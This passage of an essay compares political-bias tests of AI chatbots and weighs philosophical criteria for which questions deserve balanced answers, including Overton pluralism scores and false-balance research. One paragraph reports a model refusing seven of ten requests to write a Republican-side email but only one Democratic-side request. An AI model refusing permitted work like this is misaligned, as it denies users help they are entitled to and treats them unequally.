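| Anthropic, 2025: even-handed pairs | 94% (Sonnet 4.5) | 89% (GPT-5) | 97% (2.5 Pro) | 96% (4) | 66% (4 Maverick) |
| Slant survey, 2025: perceived lean (negative = Democratic) | – | −0.17 (o3) | −0.02 (2.5 Pro) | – | – |
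| Stray and colleagues, 2026: liberal minus conservative approval | 0.06 (Opus 4.6) | 0.12 (GPT 5.4) | 0.07 (3 Flash) | 0.01 (4.1) | 0.10 (Maverick) |
| Schaul, 2026: answers with only left-leaning arguments | 43% (Opus 4.8) | 80% (GPT-5.5) | Under 10% | – | – |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026: Swedish texts | Similar to most others | Most balanced | Similar to most others | Furthest right | – |
| Convovo, 2026: forced choice of candidate | – | 97% Democratic (GPT-6.1 Sol) | – | 92% Republican (4.7) | – |

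Some of the disagreement arises because the tests covered different model versions, and hardly any model appears in two rows. One exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did well both with Anthropic's automated grader and with thousands of Americans who looked for slant. Because the two methods used different questions and different judges, their agreement is much better evidence than agreement between two language models.

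The tests also measure different things. Anthropic's pairs mostly measure how well a model argues when asked to, which matters more to a user who wants help with an essay. Convovo's question measures which side a model picks when it has to, which matters more to a user who asks whom to vote for. The same version of a model could help both sides about equally, as Grok 4 did, and still nearly always choose Republicans, as Grok 4.7 did, just as a lawyer can argue either side of a case equally well and still vote Republican.

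OpenAI's results vary the most. A plausible explanation is that its models lean left by default, and that their training in balance usually hides this except when they have little room to answer or must name a candidate. The Stochastic Parrot found a trace of this lean in an ordinary writing task. When asked ten times for each side to write an email to a neighbour, GPT-6 Luna refused seven times for the Republican side and once for the Democratic side. One pair of requests is weak evidence, but an average over 1,350 pairs could easily hide a failure like this.

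Grok's position to the right of other models in the Swedish study may be partly deliberate. Chalmers University of Technology notes that Elon Musk has said he wants the model to be closer to his views. That wouldn't explain why Americans saw Grok as left-leaning in 2025, unless the model changed afterwards or its lean varies widely by subject.

There are so many tests that a company can usually find one on which it does well. In a 2025 statement, Anthropic answered accusations of bias by citing a study from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better than most rivals. It also cited the survey of perceived slant, in which respondents rated many other companies' models as more biased. Both citations were relevant, but neither study covered the models Anthropic was then selling. A buyer such as the US government could avoid this problem by choosing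 several tests in advance and requiring every vendor to run all of them on a single released version of its model, with the system prompt that users will get.

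## Where legitimate disagreement ends

Before anyone can test whether a model is even-handed, someone has to decide which questions deserve even-handed treatment. Every view of objectivity depends on the same decision, because none of them recommends giving two sides of every question. Three examples show why the decision is hard:

- **Are humans warming the climate?** The evidence that they are is overwhelming, but many people doubt it.
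- **Should governments tax carbon?** People who agree about the climate still disagree about this, partly because they weigh today's fuel bills against future damage differently.
- **Should a racial group have fewer rights than others?** Some people think so, and no measurement refutes them in the way that temperature records refute someone who denies warming.

Many people would want an AI system to give a plain yes on the climate, a plain no on racial rights and a balanced answer on the tax. It is hard to find one criterion that justifies all three answers.

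A single political question can involve both legitimate disagreement and settled facts. A balanced answer on the carbon tax should mention its cost to poor households. But if the answer also lists "humans aren't warming the climate" as an argument against the tax, it treats a settled question as open.

Philosophers of education have argued about this for decades, because teachers face a similar choice. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, explains the usual distinction between teaching a claim "directively", to persuade students that it is true or false, and teaching it "non-directively", only to help them understand it.

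### Actual disagreement

The simplest criterion is that a question is controversial if a number of people dispute it. *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (Bertucio, 2016) traces this criterion to Charles Bailey, who proposed it in 1971. A developer could apply it with an opinion poll, without judging who is right. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy defend a related criterion on the grounds that students should be ready for the political debates they will meet, even if some of the positions are irrational.

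However, all three questions could count as open under this criterion. In 2014 a California school asked 13- and 14-year-olds to examine whether the Holocaust had happened or was propaganda. Bertucio points out that Bailey's criterion would allow the assignment, because Holocaust deniers exist. Requiring a minimum level of support would exclude the views of tiny groups, but not climate denial, or racism in a society where racism is common.

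### What false balance does to readers

An answer can create false balance even if every sentence in it is accurate. For example, giving climate scientists and doubters a paragraph each suggests that experts are evenly split.

In experiments for a 2016 paper on journalistic false balance, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed everyone how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some people also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments thought the experts agreed less, and they were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one. Megan Imundo and David Rapp similarly found in 2021 that people who read two opposing views on climate change, presented as equals, gave lower estimates of how much scientists agree.

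These experiments used short written material, whereas a chatbot's user can ask which side has more evidence. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model could state how much support or certainty each answer has. Koehler's result still counts against this remedy, because the paired comments misled participants even though they saw the numbers. A chatbot would probably do better to say which view the evidence supports before explaining what doubters argue and how scientists reply.

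Giving each side a paragraph of equal length is less misleading when experts are divided. The philosopher Emily Robertson, as summarised by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, separates disputes between experts and the public from disputes among experts. The dispute over whether humans are causing global warming is mainly between experts and part of the public. The effect of minimum wages on jobs divides economists as well as the public.

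### Disagreement among reasonable people

A developer could count only disagreements among reasonable people as legitimate. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that free societies always contain conflicting but reasonable outlooks, a condition he called reasonable pluralism. Honest people reach different conclusions because evidence is complicated, ideas such as fairness are vague, and their lives differ. For Rawls, reasonable people want to cooperate with others as equals on fair terms, and they accept that such disagreements will last.

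Disagreement about a carbon tax is legitimate because two fair-minded people can weigh present and future costs differently. The view that a racial group should have fewer rights falls outside legitimate disagreement because someone who holds it doesn't treat others as equals.

The criterion works less well for questions about the climate, because a fair-minded person can be badly misinformed. It also gives a great deal of power to whoever decides who is reasonable. Fisher and colleagues, who borrow Rawls's term for one of their techniques, say he left "reasonable" vague on purpose.

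Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues that when liberals limit what schools teach to what reasonable citizens can accept, their view either has absurd consequences or has to undermine itself to avoid them. For example, if people who deny global warming count as reasonable, schools could not teach that it is real. If they don't count as reasonable because they ignore the evidence, the liberals are relying on evidence and not on what reasonable people accept.

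### Disagreement that survives evidence and argument

In 1981 Robert Dearden proposed that a question is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". This test depends on the views themselves instead of the people who hold them. Michael Hand defended this "epistemic criterion" in 2008 and still does in *Revisited* (2026). In Tillson's summary, teachers should teach what people know to be true, correct what people know to be false, and present unsettled claims as possible if they are live options.

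Hand's main worry about the alternatives is that if a teacher stays neutral whenever people disagree, students may conclude that consensus justifies belief, rather than evidence and argument. A chatbot that balanced every disputed question could teach its users the same lesson.

The criterion calls for a plain answer on the climate and a balanced one on the carbon tax. It calls for a plain answer on racial rights only if argument can settle moral questions, which Douglas thinks it sometimes can. She objects to balance when racist values mark one end of the range, because she thinks there are good moral reasons to reject those values. A carbon tax involves both of her examples of legitimate conflicts: local industrial jobs against harm to health and the environment, and the needs of people now against those of future generations.

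Bertucio doubts that the criterion can work for moral questions. Dearden defined reason as the public knowledge and standards of proof that people have developed so far, which explains how questions can close. People once had reason to disagree about the far side of the moon, and on many points they no longer do. But in a racist society, the prevailing standards may support racism. Bertucio also agrees with the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre that modern moral debate has no shared standards. If so, people who declare a moral question closed are only stating their preferences, and the majority or the loudest group decides which questions count as closed.

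This objection is strong for abortion but weaker for racial rights. Defenders of racial hierarchy have usually relied on false claims about other groups' abilities, or on principles they would reject if applied to their own group. People who share no moral theory can still use evidence to refute those claims and argument to expose the inconsistency.

Other critics accept a narrower criterion or a looser one. Tillson rejects Hand's two main arguments but keeps the criterion for "momentous" claims, those about which false beliefs do serious harm, which would include claims about the climate. On this view, the harm an error could do affects what a teacher should teach, much as inductive risk affects how much evidence is enough. Warnick and Smith argue that whether a question is settled doesn't determine how directively to teach it, because learning to be rational has several parts. Similarly,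 a chatbot can give a plain answer and still show its reasoning.

### Values that a democracy presupposes

A developer could avoid the debate about moral knowledge by appealing to democracy. People who vote and argue as equals already presuppose that no race has fewer rights than another, so a chatbot could say so plainly without first having to prove that people are equal.

This is safer than teaching whatever moral claims the community agrees on, an approach Tillson also describes, because a community can agree on something undemocratic, though the usual examples are attractive ones, such as that slavery is wrong and that women deserve the vote.

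An appeal to democracy can't settle whether humans are warming the climate, however, and it is easy to apply too broadly. People on both sides of disputes over hate speech, campaign spending or votes for prisoners claim that democracy requires what they want. Bertucio adds that liberal principles are not self-evident and compete with other views. In a country that isn't a democracy, a developer could still defend equal rights but couldn't claim that the country's institutions already presuppose them.

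### Overton pluralism

AI researchers have tried to measure how much of the range of legitimate disagreement a model covers. Sorensen and colleagues call a response "Overton-pluralistic" if it contains every reasonable answer to the question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" defines an answer as correct if people can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. An answer can therefore count as reasonable because of its evidence or because many people believe it, and these two criteria conflict over climate change. Scientists have verified that humans are warming the climate, but so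 many people deny this that the denial could count as reasonable too. Developers may also exclude answers for other reasons, such as safety.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a score. If W(x) is the set of reasonable views on question x, and M is a model, then

Coverage(M, x) = (views in W(x) that M's answer represents) / (all views in W(x))

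A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage across all the questions, so a perfect score is 1.

The researchers recruited 1,209 people in the United States and gave each three of 60 questions. Fifteen questions were political, and the rest concerned subjects such as family, work and religion. Participants wrote their own view and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented it. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. Software then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group stood for one view. An answer counted as covering a view if that group gave it an average rating of at least 4.

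On a question about carbon emissions, the software found four views. OpenAI's o4-mini represented only the view that favoured regulation, held by about 80% of participants, so its coverage was 1/4, or 0.25. Llama 4 Maverick also got 0.25, because it represented only the view that climate policy should be balanced against the economy, held by about 5%. A second version of the score weights each view by its number of supporters, which gives o4-mini 0.80 and Llama 0.05.

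The models averaged 0.39 overall. After adjustment for question difficulty, scores ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3, and only Gemma's differed reliably from the average. The eight models' answers combined covered only 0.69 of the views. Scores on the political questions alone were lower, from 0.22 for DeepSeek V3 to 0.36 for o4-mini. An automated grader later scored three newer models on those questions, giving 0.35 to Grok 4, 0.33 to GPT-5.1 and 0.19 to Gemini 3 Pro. The grader was only slightly better at predicting a person's rating than the average of that person's other ratings.

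### What the OvertonScore rewards

Models that Americans had earlier rated as less slanted tended to have lower OvertonScores (correlation −0.41), but with only seven models, this could easily be chance. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland, centrist answer can avoid slant by leaving out minority views.

The score may also reward agreement. A reader might say that a fair answer only partly represents her view because it gives half its space to her opponents. On gun control, seven of the eight models covered none of the six views, which suggests that participants wanted more than a mention.

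Stray and colleagues object to rewarding coverage alone. Their objection applies to the formula, which does not account for the drawbacks of adding views. In the survey, however, an added view could lower other groups' ratings and so reduce the score.

A more serious problem is that nobody checked whether the views were reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues had suggested polling people about whether a view is reasonable or setting a minimum level of support, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues used the groups that the software found. On gay conversion therapy, the software found 13 groups among about 61 people, and the published percentages imply that at least eight had only one member. The unweighted score counts one person's view as much as a view that dozens share. If that person wanted a racial group to have fewer rights, a model would lose points for leaving the view out.

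*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes pairing coverage with a second measure:

Validity = (views in the answer that people support) / (all views in the answer)

An answer that gave all four views on carbon emissions and four more that nobody held would have a coverage of 1 but a validity of 0.5. Measuring validity would penalize invented views, but not odious ones that people hold.

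### Who fixes the range, and what happens when it moves

*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks what counts as reasonable, "and for whom?" For the OvertonScore, this was decided by the participants on a research platform and the researchers who chose the questions and the software's settings. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used an existing test that, according to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, looks for values from a fixed list. Training raised a small model's average score on that test to 41.3, compared with 23.2 for prompting. The choice of list matters because such training would not encourage a model to include a view missing from the list.

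*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models cover fewer views once a user reveals their own belief.

The range of legitimate disagreement also changes over time. In the United States, same-sex marriage went from a fringe proposal to one with majority support within a generation. Some teachers in Hess and McAvoy's study wanted to teach its validity as a closed question, which opponents saw as taking sides in an unresolved dispute. A chatbot that followed public opinion could speed up such changes. If it left out a view because few people held it, even fewer might come to hold it, and the next survey would then seem to justify the omission. Conversely, a well-funded campaign could get a fringe view included by raising its support just above the threshold.

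A threshold based on public support can also give different results in different countries. Suppose a developer includes every view with at least 10% support, and that 20% of people in one country but only 4% in another think a minority group should have fewer rights. The chatbot would treat the question as open only in the first country, where the minority is in more danger.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests letting the set of views vary between groups. This makes sense for a carbon tax, because a country that burns a lot of coal faces different costs, but not for the cause of global warming, which is the same everywhere.

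### Whether a procedure can draw the line

Dearden recognised that serious people may disagree about whether a question is controversial, and wondered whether voting or experts could settle it. Forum AI uses both. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, when its experts disagree deeply, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary, though another equally qualified panel might decide differently. A written rule may not remove the difficulty either. Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree for choosing how a model should answer, but admit that "Is climate change caused by human activity?" is hard to place in it.

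A procedure can still sort many questions without assuming the answers. A developer could ask climate scientists how strong the evidence is, without asking them how a chatbot should respond. It could also ask people with different politics which questions they consider open, rather than what they think the answers are. An opponent of carbon taxes may well accept that supporters have a reasonable case. Dearden himself remarked that people often agree that a matter is controversial.

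A procedure can't settle whether all races should have equal rights without assuming an answer, because it must first decide who takes part. Whether everyone's vote counts equally or some people's votes count for less, the choice already depends on a view about equal rights. The developer therefore has to take a moral position first, as it does when it decides whether to admit racist critics. But that position doesn't settle the carbon tax, and the developer can state it openly and defend it.

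### How the views of objectivity compare

| View | Human-caused warming | Carbon tax | Fewer rights for a racial group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the facts | Plain answer | Evidence on the effects, with the value judgement left to the user | No verdict, because the question is about values |
| Same rules for everyone | Depends on the rules; a plain answer under OpenAI's | Both sides under OpenAI's rules | A plain answer under OpenAI's rules |
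| Approval from opposing sides | Outside its scope | Balanced answer | Balanced answer, if supporters count as a side |
| Open criticism | Plain answer, with replies to doubters | Both sides, after critics have tested them | Plain answer, because the debate requires equal authority |
| Standpoint theory | Plain answer, with questions from people whom warming harms most | Starts from people who would bear the costs of the tax or of inaction | Plain answer, because the theory opposes such hierarchies |

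The views come closest to agreeing on the carbon tax. Racial rights are the hardest case for maximum equal approval and for a strict version of keeping to the facts, which would leave the decision to the user. Under maximum equal approval, Stray and colleagues make an exception for incitement to violence, but it would not exclude a polite racist. Their standard also covers only questions of value, so someone has to decide which questions those are before anyone measures approval.

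The most defensible approach is probably to combine the epistemic criterion with an openly stated commitment to equal rights. The criterion handles questions about the climate and the carbon tax, and the commitment covers racial rights without first requiring agreement about moral knowledge.

### Evidence that would favour one criterion

To test part of this, researchers could randomly assign people who doubt human-caused warming to get a balanced answer, a plain answer, or a plain answer that also explains the doubters' arguments, and then follow them for several months. If people who got plain answers came to hold more accurate beliefs and kept using the chatbot, that would support the epistemic criterion. If they left for a chatbot that agreed with them and ended up worse informed, that would be a practical reason to go by actual disagreement.

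Researchers could also ask panels from different parties and countries to sort the same 200 questions into open and settled, using one criterion at a time. Bertucio says that the epistemic criterion reduces to majority opinion. He would be wrong if liberal and conservative panels mostly agreed on which questions the evidence leaves open, and right if each panel treated questions as settled when its own side felt confident about them.

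Researchers could also test each criterion on old disputes, applying it using only what people knew at the time and counting how often it treated a question as settled too early. Most American geologists rejected continental drift for decades, until evidence from the sea floor changed their minds in the 1960s, so a criterion that deferred to their consensus would have failed. This test is harder to run on moral questions, because researchers would have to judge the results by today's moral views.
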